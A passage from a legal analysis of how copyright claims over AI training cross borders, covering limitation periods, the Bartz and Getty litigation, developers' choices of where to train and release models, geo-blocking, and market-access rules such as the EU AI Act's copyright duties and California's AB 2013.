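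The law governing the claim may matter more than where the class action took place, because under Article 15(h) that law also determines whether the limitation period is suspended. A London judge deciding a claim under American copyright could be asked to apply *American Pipe* as part of American law, although it is unclear whether that rule protects people who later sue outside the United States. An author suing under British copyright would get no extra time. Authors outside the United States are safer treating their own country's deadline as unaffected by any American class action.

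### The EU's new product liability rules

Copyright deadlines do not apply when an AI system injures someone or damages property. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It does not compensate authors for lost licence fees.

An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should reasonably have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. This resembles Canada's copyright rule, except that the period doesn't start until the claimant can also be expected to identify the company. This difference matters when one developer trained a model, another adapted it and a third built it into an app.

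The Directive adds a final cut-off of ten years from when the company placed the product on the market. The cut-off is 25 years for people who could not sue earlier because a personal injury took a long time to appear, such as a patient who develops cancer long after faulty software set a radiation dose too high. The ten years can pass before a victim is hurt, because they do not start with the injury.

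Unlike copyright law, the Directive also deals directly with updates. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and a software update or continued learning after release can substantially modify an AI system. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. For example, an update that let a chatbot recommend doses of medicine might qualify.

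The chatbot in the example came out in December 2022, so the EU's 1985 directive applies to it, although lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software. The 1985 directive also sets a limit of three years from knowledge and a ten-year cut-off, which would fall on 1 December 2032. If the developer replaces the model with a substantially modified one on 1 February 2027, the new rules apply to that version, and claims over its defects can continue until 1 February 2037.

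## How claimants choose courts and developers choose places

The publisher in the running example could have sued in any of several countries before its time to sue ran out, and the developer could have copied and trained in any of several before it released anything. Each could use that choice to its advantage, the publisher through forum shopping and the developer through regulatory arbitrage.

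Most claimants against AI developers have sued at home. ANI went to court in Delhi, the Canadian newspapers in Toronto, Like Company in Budapest and GEMA in Munich. In March 2025 French associations of authors and publishers sued Meta in Paris. Local judges know the claimant's language and industry, and local legislators are likely to notice their rulings. But the claimant's own copyright law usually does not cover training that took place in the United States.

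### What draws claimants to a court

American courts can award the most money. Under the US Copyright Act, an owner can ask for statutory damages, a sum that the court or jury sets without proof of loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Suppose the developer in the example copied 2,000 of the publisher's articles, and the publisher had registered each one with the US Copyright Office soon after publication. If the copying was infringement, the publisher would normally receive at least $1.5 million. Not having to prove loss matters in AI cases because it is very hard to tell what one article contributed to a model or what its owner lost.

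Class actions multiply these sums because a few people can sue on behalf of everyone who fits the court's definition of the class, except those who opt out. Three writers could afford to sue Anthropic because the lawyers in class actions usually work for a share of the money recovered, and a claimant who loses is less likely than in England to have to pay the other side's lawyers.

American courts also order much wider disclosure of documents before trial than courts in most other countries, which helps claimants when the developer holds the evidence. In *Bartz*, the authors' lawyers used this process to find out how many books Anthropic had pirated, and so enlarged the class.

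German courts have specialist copyright chambers, and the loser pays costs on a fixed scale linked to the value of the claim. A collecting society can also sue over its members' songs, so songwriters don't have to sue individually. The collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI in November 2024 and had a judgment a year later. German law has no equivalent of American statutory damages, and owners usually recover what a licence would have cost. A German suit is therefore better for establishing a principle and then negotiating a licence than for winning a very large sum.

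The main rights are the same across the EU, but the remedies are not. The IPKat points out that some national courts routinely grant copyright injunctions covering the whole Union, while other member states do not have them. A copyright owner who can choose which member state to sue in therefore has a reason to compare their remedies.

Canada has statutory damages too, normally C$500 to C$20,000 per work for commercial infringement, and copyright owners can claim them without registering their works. This makes an Ontario court attractive to the newspapers suing OpenAI, as long as the judge finds copying that Canadian law covers. India lets copyright owners sue where they do business, which makes Delhi convenient for ANI.

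China may be more open to claims over training abroad. According to DLA Piper's *Can AI training result in copyright infringement* (2026), a claimant may be able to sue there even if the training took place elsewhere, provided Chinese copyright protects the material. The firm adds that China's internet regulator can act against a provider whose model violates Chinese law, including copyright law. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so this matters mainly for Chinese developers.

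### The *Bartz* settlement and the registration rule

The settlement in *Bartz v Anthropic* shows how much the American system can deliver to claimants. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the number of works at 482,460, so the settlement comes to about $3,000 per work, four times the statutory minimum of $750. A jury could have awarded up to $150,000 per work, or about $72 billion in total. That possibility helps explain why Anthropic settled even though Judge Alsup had already ruled that training on books was fair use.

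Authors do not receive the full $3,000. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.56 million, or about $210 per book, just over half of what the lawyers had requested. The author and publisher divide the rest under their contract or, for non-educational books, by a default split if they choose it.

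A book qualified only if it met all of these conditions:

- Anthropic had downloaded it from one of the two libraries.
- It had an ISBN, the standard book number, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent.
- Someone had registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- The registration came before Anthropic downloaded the book, or within three months of publication.

The registration rule follows from American law. An owner who registers too late cannot claim statutory damages, and a registration made within five years of publication counts as evidence of who owns the book. If owners of unregistered books had joined the class, each would have had to prove their own loss, and the court could hardly have tried hundreds of thousands of such claims together.

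The settlement was open to owners of any nationality, and the organisers advertised it in Canadian newspapers as well as American ones. However, Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* points out that foreign owners are less likely to have American registrations. In most countries copyright arises automatically, so publishers there have little reason to register in the United States. Eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, were among those who objected to the limits of the class. The judge overruled them because owners outside the class have no standing to object and the settlement leaves their claims intact.

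The number of books the registration rule excluded is uncertain. According to Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, the rule removed about 2.5 million titles. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* reports that owners claimed for 447,576 works, or about 7 percent of the roughly seven million that Anthropic pirated. The share of distinct titles claimed is probably higher, because pirate libraries hold many duplicate files. Law professor Lea Bishop objected to the settlement partly because of the registration rule.

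The excluded owners can still sue, but on worse terms. To comply with the Berne Convention, the United States lets owners of foreign works sue without registering them. The owners still need registration to claim statutory damages or recover their lawyers' fees. The Milanese publisher would therefore have to prove its own loss or Anthropic's profit from one novel, and its lawyers would probably cost more than it could win.

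Some authors' groups now advise their members to register. The New Zealand Society of Authors' *What Authors Need to Know About the $1.5 Billion Anthropic Settlement* reports that lawyers at the UK Society of Authors think American registration would be useful for future settlements. This is good advice for new books, but registering an old book now would not normally bring statutory damages for copying that had already begun.

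The settlement is also a poor guide to the price of training on books. The Associated Press (2026) described it as compensation for using pirated copies to train Claude, but Anthropic stated in the agreement that it had not used either library to train any commercially released model. Authors gave up claims only over how Anthropic acquired and copied their books up to 25 August 2025, and kept any claims over Claude's answers or Anthropic's later conduct.

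### Getty's suits in London and the United States

Getty Images could not bring its whole dispute with Stability AI before one court. It sued in London in January 2023 because Stability is an English company and Getty hoped to show that some of the training had taken place in the UK. On 3 February it also sued in Delaware. PetaPixel's *Getty Images Drops Main Copyright Claims Against Stability AI* (2025) reports that Getty sought $1.7 billion there over more than 12 million images.

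In London, Justice Joanna Smith refused in December 2023 to dismiss the training claim early, because the evidence did not rule out that some of the training had happened in the UK. Getty prepared the claim for another year and a half, then abandoned it. Getty had a stronger case that training had happened in the United States, where the machines were, but its suit in Delaware had made little progress. According to Daily Journal's *Getty Images sues Stability AI in SF over alleged image theft* (2025), Getty dropped that suit amid disputes over jurisdiction and disclosure. It filed again the same day, 14 August 2025, in San Francisco, a venue that Stability had favoured and Getty had resisted.

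Stability accepted the San Francisco court's jurisdiction. Getty refiled about a week before the third anniversary of Stable Diffusion's public release, and a later filing could have led to a dispute over the three-year limitation period. On 23 April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson ruled on Stability's motion to dismiss six of the seven claims (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). She dismissed a claim that Stability had attached false copyright information to its pictures, but allowed Getty to amend it. The trade mark and unfair competition claims went ahead, as did the copyright claim, which Stability had not challenged. More than three years after Getty first sued in the United States, no American judge had decided whether the training was lawful.

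Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, said the company was spending "millions and millions of dollars" on one case (PetaPixel, *Getty Images ‘Spending Millions’ Fighting Stability AI in Court Over Copyright*, 2025). After the London judgment, Getty Images (2025) said it had spent millions of pounds fighting a single company that it still had to pursue elsewhere.

Getty hopes to recover some of that investment by using the English court's findings of fact in California, especially the finding that Stability trained on Getty's photographs. The American judge would decide how much weight to give them. American courts generally treat an issue as settled between the parties only if the earlier judgment depended on it. It is doubtful that the English judgment depended on the training finding, because Getty had dropped its training claim.

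An argument made in one court can also hurt the claimant in another. In London, Getty did not claim that the weights stored any of its photographs. Its Californian complaint links the distorted watermarks to memorisation, and Thompson relied on that link when she found that Getty had not shown deliberate concealment. Stability will probably quote the London position if Getty argues in California that the model contains copies. The two positions may be consistent, since a model could memorise a watermark that appears on millions of pictures without memorising any one picture.

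Suing only in California might have been cheaper and quicker, but Getty would have given up its English trade mark win and its pending appeal over imported models. Few claimants could afford both cases, and an individual photographer could not afford even one.

### The choices open to a developer

A developer's most important choice is where to copy works and train its models, because that ordinarily decides whose copyright law covers the copying. The developer also chooses which company in its group sells to customers. Google Ireland, rather than its American parent, is the defendant in *Like Company*. If the subsidiary that sells subscriptions did not train the model, a court may have jurisdiction over the subsidiary but not over the company that did the copying. Claimants usually respond by suing several companies in the group, as the Ontario publishers did with OpenAI.

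A developer can also get data from someone else. Stability, for example, got data from LAION, whose copying a Hamburg court excused as research. The developer still needs a defence for the copies it makes itself, but the arrangement can spread responsibility across organisations in different countries and leave a claimant unsure whom to sue.

Finally, a developer can choose where to release a model and when. This is the choice that developers have used most visibly.

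| Product | What the developer did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Opened in the United States and UK in March 2023 and in the EU that July | Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information about privacy |
| Apple Intelligence | Launched in the United States in October 2024 and on iPhones in the EU about five months later | Apple blamed EU competition rules |
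| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Released in December 2024, and in the EU and UK in late February 2025 | OpenAI gave no detailed reason |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Has refused licences to people and companies based in the EU since April 2025 | Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation for withholding earlier image-reading models |

The Llama 4 exclusion covers multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, and all the released Llama 4 models are multimodal. It does not apply to people who use a finished product that contains the model, so the model's answers can still reach Europe. A software company in Lyon, for example, may not build on the Llama 4 weights, but its employees may use an American app that does.

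None of these companies gave copyright as its reason, and most pointed to privacy or competition law. The delays to Bard, Apple Intelligence and Sora lasted only a few months. Still, they show that developers will treat Europe differently when its law is inconvenient, and a stricter copyright rule could have the same effect. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of possible reforms, considers requiring imported models to have complied with British copyright law during development. It warns that some developers might delay their models in the UK or leave altogether if licences cost too much relative to what they earn there.

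That is a forecast, and developers have an interest in encouraging such forecasts. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and it has remained there.

### What geo-blocking achieves

A developer that withholds its service from a country usually relies on geo-blocking, which estimates visitors' locations from their internet addresses and blocks those in certain places. Visitors can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be somewhere else. If a court held the developer responsible for every visitor who did this, geo-blocking would provide almost no legal protection.

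The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this problem in a case about Anne Frank's manuscripts. Copyright in parts of them lasts until 2037 in the Netherlands but has expired in Belgium. In 2021 the Anne Frank Foundation in Amsterdam and its partners published a free scholarly edition online and blocked visitors from countries where copyright still applied. A Belgian association owned the site, according to *CJEU rules on geo-blocking and VPN use in Anne Frank copyright case* (2026) by De Brauw, the firm that represented the Foundation and its partners. The Anne Frank Fund, which owns the copyright, sued because Dutch readers could still open the site with a VPN.

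Advocate General Rantos had advised that a website can communicate a work to the public in a country without targeting that country. On 9 July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the publisher must block visitors from countries where the work is still in copyright, and that state-of-the-art geo-blocking is enough even though a VPN can defeat it. The Court reasoned that such a block protects the owner's interests without depriving people elsewhere of a work that is free of copyright there, according to its *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026). If the block is not effective, the publisher is responsible for the communication, not the VPN provider. According to CMS's *Geo-Blocking, VPNs and Territorial Reach* (2026), the decision could have significant consequences for online platforms.

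The ruling concerned a free website and a work that had entered the public domain in some member states, so applying it to AI would extend it. Its reasoning should still help a developer that blocks its chatbot in Germany to avoid claims over German lyrics. Geo-blocking would probably also weaken the case for jurisdiction in courts that base jurisdiction on accessibility, and in American courts that follow *Lang Van v VNG*.

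Geo-blocking is much less useful for weights that anyone can download, because someone outside Europe can post a copy on a site that blocks nobody. The Llama 4 clause is weaker still, because it is a licence term and the Court required a technological measure. If the weights contained a protected work and a European downloaded them from Meta, Meta would probably need some technical barrier to benefit from the ruling.

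Geo-blocking also does not change where training happened. The Californian developer could block every user in Canada and Germany and still owe the publisher damages for copying its articles onto American machines. It would also lose those customers, which would matter much more to a company selling subscriptions than to a foundation giving away a scholarly text.

### Has copyright law moved any training?

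Where developers train AI models is much better documented than why they train them there. The UK Government said it knew of no frontier models (the most advanced ones) being trained in British data centres, and that most frontier training takes place in countries such as the United States. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they tracked, and China about 15 percent.

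British copyright law is strict about commercial training, so these figures fit the theory that developers avoid strict copyright law. Developers told the British government that copyright law and litigation were barriers to training frontier models in the UK. *Permission to Learn*, in which the think tank Onward argues for a broader exception, says that major developers, including British ones, train abroad because the UK lacks one. Stability AI, for example, is a British company that trained in the United States.

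However, developers could also have chosen to train in the United States for reasons unrelated to copyright. Stability used Amazon's machines, and the United States has the specialised chips, cheap power and many of the engineers who know how to run large clusters. Mallesons' *Australia's next AI bottleneck* (2026), which argues that copyright will limit training in Australia, lists renewable energy, capital, data centres and connectivity among the other things investors consider. The British assessment also describes the effect of a broad exception as uncertain and dependent on other barriers. There is no move to explain in the case of the leading American companies, which train mostly in their own country.

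Japan and Singapore provide a better test because both have broad copyright exceptions for commercial training. If copyright were the main reason developers choose a location, the largest models would come from these countries by now, and they do not.

Douzenis, in *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation*, compares seven Asia-Pacific economies and finds that those with clearer and more flexible rules tend to do better, particularly in AI research. Singapore does well on both rules and research, while Australia has the least flexible rules and a modest record in frontier research. He also cites research finding that countries with permissive copyright produced 38 percent more AI patents than restrictive ones. These are correlations among countries that differ in many other ways, and a government that wants an AI industry may both loosen its copyright law and spend heavily on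 research. Counts of patents and start-ups also don't measure where developers train their models. Douzenis cites Japan as evidence that favourable copyright rules cannot make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

Developers do move training when a law affects something they cannot do without. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. The lack of similar reports of regulatory arbitrage to avoid copyright law probably means that the benefit of moving has been smaller.

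No comparable case is known of a developer moving a training run because of copyright law. Such cases may exist, because developers seldom say where they train and have good reason not to give copyright as the motive. An email saying "train it in Singapore to avoid the British rules" would be strong evidence for a claimant trying to prove wilful infringement.

Much of the public argument comes from lobbies that benefit from the idea that developers can move to other jurisdictions. AI companies use it to ask for looser rules. *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations for Global AI Leadership* (2026), by the American technology trade association CCIA, recommends that the United States promote text and data mining exceptions abroad to reduce legal fragmentation. Copyright owners use the same idea to ask for stricter rules on imported models, as the BPI has done in connection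 with Getty's appeal. Legislators have responded too. According to Quintais, whose paper was part of a project supported by Meta and Google, Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act aims to prevent regulatory arbitrage. There is very strong evidence that developers face different laws, and *Location Is All You Need* (Rättzén, 2024) finds considerable divergence between jurisdictions over training. But there is only weak evidence that these differences have changed where any leading developer trains its models.

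### The laxest law or the strictest market

Differences between countries' laws lead to two predictions. One is a race to the laxest law, in which developers train wherever the rules are loosest and governments loosen their own rules to compete. The other is a drift towards the rules of the strictest large market, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect when that market is Europe. A company that wants European customers adopts European rules everywhere because running one version is cheaper than running several.

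Developers, at least, have not so far rushed to train in countries with looser copyright rules. Training is concentrated in the United States, where courts can award up to $150,000 per work and judges disagree about fair use. Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment arose from copying there. Some governments have also declined to loosen their rules. Australia refused a copyright exception in 2025, and the UK Government said in March 2026 that it would not reform its law until it was confident of the results.

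The Brussels effect depends on a product being hard to divide between markets, and AI models are only partly hard to divide. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for each country, because one set of weights comes from one body of data. But it can easily change where it offers the model, what the chatbot refuses to say and who may download the weights. Meta responded to European rules by excluding European businesses from Llama 4, and other developers delayed releases in Europe. These responses did not bring products elsewhere closer to European rules.

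There is some evidence that developers are applying a European rule on data collection elsewhere. Google lets websites, including those outside Europe, keep their pages out of its AI training through a setting called Google-Extended. Only EU law makes such an opt-out a condition of a copyright exception for commercial use. The setting may also be an easy precaution against American lawsuits, and Google chose to offer it everywhere when it had no clear duty to do so.

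The record fits neither prediction well. Developers have mostly trained where they already had chips, power and staff, and adjusted their products to particular countries afterwards. That could change if legal costs grew. A win for Getty on appeal would make British law matter to training anywhere, and American appeals courts could still decide that training a general chatbot on copyrighted books is not fair use. Moving training to Tokyo would then be worth much more than it was when Anthropic settled, though it would not protect a developer whose main market applied its own rules to imported models.

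## Laws that apply to any model offered in a market

A legislature that worries about training abroad can regulate the offer of a model in its market instead of the copying done to train it. The duty then falls on whoever supplies the model in the territory, so a developer can't avoid it by training on machines rented in another country, only by staying out of the market.

Countries have long regulated goods this way. A toy factory in Vietnam does not have to follow European safety law, but its toys must meet European standards to be sold in Paris. Some market-access rules also cover how a product is made. California bans the sale of pork from pigs whose breeders kept them in very small pens. The US Supreme Court let the ban stand in *National Pork Producers v Ross* (2023), even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

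Rules about training data resemble the pork ban more than the toy standard. A chatbot is no more dangerous to its users if its developer ignored publishers' opt-outs. A rule requiring developers to honour opt-outs protects authors and competing developers, so the comparison with product safety is limited.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025. Under Article 2, the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time in the course of business, for payment or free of charge.

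The Act can apply to a model even if its weights never enter Europe. According to Quintais, if a company builds its model into its own chatbot, both the model and the chatbot must comply. The Californian developer in the running example therefore falls under the Act when its chatbot answers a user in Munich from servers in Virginia, although German copyright law does not cover the weights on those servers.

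A developer can also fall outside the Act by refusing to supply Europe, as Meta did with Llama 4. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. That company would take on the provider's duties, including having a copyright policy for training it had no part in.

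The European Commission's current official text of *Article 53* of the EU AI Act contains two copyright duties. Article 53(1)(c) requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to "identify and comply with" the opt-outs that copyright owners make under the text and data mining exception. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but must still meet both copyright duties.

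The summary must follow the Commission's template (Clifford Chance, 2025). A large developer must list the top 10 percent of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. The list would probably include a national newspaper's site but not a novelist's small personal website, and neither the newspaper nor the novelist would learn which articles or stories the developer had copied.

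Recital 106 gives the reason for requiring a copyright policy. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 106* page, every provider should meet the policy duty "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training took place, so that no developer gains an advantage in Europe by following lower copyright standards abroad.

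Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers do not have to retrain these models if correcting past actions is impossible or would be disproportionately burdensome. Both concessions would apply to the developer's 2022 chatbot, so the Act gives the publisher little help with the copying of March 2021, though it matters more for later models.

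### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, describes what a good copyright policy looks like, which Article 53 does not. Developers can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The Code's copyright chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, commits signatories to:

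- keep a written copyright policy and put named staff in charge of it
- respect paywalls, and avoid sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial-scale infringers
- use crawlers that obey robots.txt, the file in which a website tells automated visitors what they may collect, and follow other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs
- take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected training material unlawfully
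- give copyright owners a contact point and deal with their complaints

These commitments leave a large gap for second-hand data. The crawling rules cover a signatory's own crawlers and any that others run on its behalf. If a third party scraped the material independently, the chapter adds nothing to what EU copyright law already requires. Quintais reports that the first draft also asked developers to check, before contracting for a dataset, whether the supplier had respected opt-outs. Much training data comes from collections like Common Crawl, so dropping this request weakened the chapter considerably.

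Signing the Code does not protect a developer from copyright suits. The Code's copyright chapter expressly leaves the interpretation of copyright law to the courts, so a developer could follow every measure and still infringe.

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic is also on the European Commission's list of signatories. Meta refused, complaining that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the rest of the Code "overreach", according to TechInformed. No Chinese company was among the first signatories. Article 53 still applies to companies that refuse to sign.

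### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish a developer that ignored these duties. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it exercises them through its AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that these powers cover the copyright policy and the training summary as well as the safety duties. They apply wherever the developer is based, as Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) points out.

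Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers as designed to escalate. The office can first demand documents, including training summaries, and then require access to the model to evaluate it. After that, it can ask the developer to correct a breach, and it can restrict or withdraw a model that does not comply.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and to hear its side, before imposing a fine. A company can be fined just for supplying misleading information. The Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code when setting the fine, which gives developers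 another reason to sign.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force shortly before these powers did. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it postpones many of the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and enlarges the AI Office's role. The law did not change the wording of Article 53, although some developers had hoped the EU would loosen the copyright duties before anyone could enforce them.

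Copyright owners cannot sue under these provisions and, as Quintais notes, can only complain to the AI Office. Even that is awkward, because the Commission's online complaint tool covers providers of AI systems, such as chatbots, while a separate channel for complaints about the underlying models is open to companies that build products on them. A newspaper could report a developer's chatbot, but the copyright duties apply to the developer as provider of the model. The newspaper may do better to use the complaints procedure for copyright owners that signatories promise under the Code.

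### Whether European opt-outs bind a developer that trains abroad

European copyright does not ordinarily cover training in Texas. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's policy duty changes this for a developer that copied nothing in Europe.

Several scholars think the AI Act extends EU copyright law beyond the Union, at least in effect. Quintais summarizes their arguments but disagrees with them. Giuseppe Abbamonte treats the copyright policy as a condition of entering the market, which follows from Article 2. Malte Stieper and Michael Denga draw a stronger conclusion from the same article. They accept that selling a model in Germany does not turn copying in another country into copying in Germany, but argue that the AI Act makes the EU's copyright directives binding on private companies outside the Union. The law firm Freshfields also thinks the Act appears to require developers that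 sell in Europe to respect opt-outs globally.

Eleonora Rosati argues from copyright law itself that a court can treat the copying as part of a larger process connected with the EU, because the copying is functionally essential to a model that people later use there. Advocate General Szpunar raised a similar idea in *Like Company* when he asked Google's lawyer about looking at the whole course of conduct.

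Quintais mainly objects that a recital cannot create a duty. Article 53 requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which applies only within the EU. In his view, Recital 106 would widen the article it is supposed to explain. He also rejects Rosati's argument, because copying works to build a model and making the finished model available are different acts under both copyright law and the AI Act. Even if the recital did bind developers, he says, ignoring it would breach the AI Act without infringing copyright. Poesen takes the same side.

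Alexander Peukert takes a middle position, though writers sometimes group him with the supporters of full reach. He would apply the policy duty to a developer that scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. In November 2024 Quintais thought this already followed from ordinary principles, because scraping a European server was a clear enough connection with Europe. By June 2025 he doubted it would work in practice, because the server that supplied a page can be hard to locate. In *Wintersteiger* (2012) the Court of Justice refused to base jurisdiction on a server whose location was uncertain.

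Much of this disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. Quintais and Poesen seem right that training in Texas does not infringe German copyright, and nothing in the AI Act clearly contradicts them. It is much harder to decide whether the Commission may keep a model out of Europe because its developer ignored European opt-outs. Article 53 requires developers to comply with "a reservation of rights", and a newspaper in Munich can make that reservation wherever the crawler's machines are. Recital 106 cannot add a new duty, but it can help to decide between two meanings that the article's wording allows.

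Market-access rules often penalise companies that obeyed the law that applied to them, though Quintais finds this odd in the case of copyright. An Iowa farmer who keeps pigs in small pens may be obeying Iowa law but still cannot sell the pork in California. The better argument for Quintais's side is that a legislature should put such a far-reaching rule in the operative text of the law, as California did, rather than in an explanation.

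Under the narrow reading, a German company that trains in Frankfurt must honour every valid opt-out, while an American competitor that does all its copying in the United States needs a copyright policy with almost nothing in it. Recital 106 is meant to prevent this disparity.

#### A model trained lawfully in Texas

Suppose the Californian developer crawls a Munich newspaper's website in January 2026. The site's robots.txt file disallows AI crawlers, but the developer's crawler saves the articles on machines in Texas anyway. The developer trains a new model there and releases it in the EU on 1 October 2026. Suppose also that the training is fair use under American law.

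The newspaper has no copyright claim over the training because German law does not cover the copying and American law excuses it. The AI Act still applies because the model was released in Europe, and the result depends on how one interprets the Act.

| Reading of the AI Act | Did the developer have to honour the opt-out? |
|---|---|
| Full reach (Abbamonte, Stieper and Denga) | Yes, because it offers the model in the EU |
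| Peukert's middle position | Yes, if the crawler took the pages from a server in the EU |
| Quintais | No, if all the relevant copying took place in the United States |

On every reading, the developer must have a policy and publish the training summary. If it signed the Code, it also promised to use crawlers that obey robots.txt. The promise does not mention territory, and a publisher would naturally read it as covering crawlers everywhere. The developer could point to another passage, which tells signatories to check national copyright rules before copying "in the territory of the relevant Member State". That warning about local law does not seem to limit a general promise about crawlers, though Quintais thought a similar draft could be read either way.

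If the Commission found a breach, it would have trouble choosing a remedy, because the developer cannot simply remove one newspaper's text from the weights. The Commission could fine the developer, restrict the model in Europe, or accept a commitment to honour opt-outs in the next model. A commitment seems the most likely result for a first offence, especially as the developer could argue that it was not negligent because it had followed a reasonable reading of a disputed law. The newspaper would receive no money in any of these cases.

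A developer could contest the broad reading by challenging a fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel or reduce it. Such a challenge might settle the meaning of Recital 106 sooner than a copyright suit, because the Commission would not first have to prove that copying took place in Europe.

### California, Britain and India

#### California's disclosure law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI, paid or free, that a developer makes available to Californians, if the developer released or substantially modified it on or after 1 January 2022. The law applies regardless of where the model was trained, so a model trained in Singapore is covered if people in Los Angeles can use it.

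The developer must post a high-level summary of its training datasets on its website. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data. The statute does not require the developer to respect an opt-out or to justify its copying. It sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices.

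Even a general disclosure can help a copyright owner. The dates when a developer collected its data matter to a claim with a three-year time limit, and a statement that the developer bought no data under licence would help a plaintiff.

xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. The trade-secret argument would be more serious if California demanded a full list of sources, since a developer's choice of data can be a real competitive advantage. It is weak against a summary that a company can write in a few paragraphs.

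#### The British report

In January 2025 the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, voted for a rule much like Recital 106. Baroness Kidron's amendments would have required general-purpose models with links to the UK to comply with British copyright law wherever the copying took place. The government had the amendments removed in the House of Commons. After months of argument, Parliament required the government only to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects.

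Both appeared in March 2026. The government no longer preferred the opt-out exception it had proposed in December 2024, and it did not commit to an import rule.

The assessment's warning that an import rule might drive developers away is more plausible for Britain than for the EU, because British law is stricter. A developer can satisfy the European exception by skipping sites that have opted out. Britain has no exception for commercial training, so a developer meeting British standards would need a licence for nearly every protected work it trained on, including millions whose owners it could not find. A British import rule would therefore work only alongside a new exception or a collective licensing system.

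#### India's compulsory licence

The compulsory licence that an Indian government committee proposed in December 2025 would cover any work that developers had lawfully accessed. A single body would collect the royalties and distribute them to copyright owners. Developers would owe nothing until they earned money from a system, and would then pay a share of its global revenue at a rate that a government committee would set.

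This avoids the hardest parts of the European scheme, because nobody has to detect opt-outs or decide where a server is. The owners also actually receive money. But a flat share of revenue doesn't reflect how much each owner's work contributed, so the collecting body would have to divide the money by some rough measure.

The proposal would work as a market-access rule only if Parliament tied payment to doing business in India. If it tied payment to copying in India, developers could train elsewhere and argue that they owed nothing. Justice Bansal's ruling in *ANI v OpenAI* creates another problem. If storing articles for training is already fair dealing, developers do not need a licence, and Parliament would have to narrow the exception before it could require payment.

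| Law or proposal | What triggers the duty | What the developer must do | Do copyright owners receive money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | Have a copyright policy and publish a training summary | No |
| California's AB 2013 | Making a system available to Californians | Publish a summary of the datasets | No |
| British import rule (considered, not adopted) | Supplying a model in the UK | Show that development met British copyright law | Yes, through licences |
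| Indian licence (proposed) | Earning money from a trained system | Pay a share of revenue | Yes, through a collecting body |

### The objections to market-access rules

Some critics object that these rules damage trade. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) observes that the new powers could worsen already tense relations between the Commission and American developers. Because most leading developers are American, many in Washington will see a European fine as a tax on American companies.

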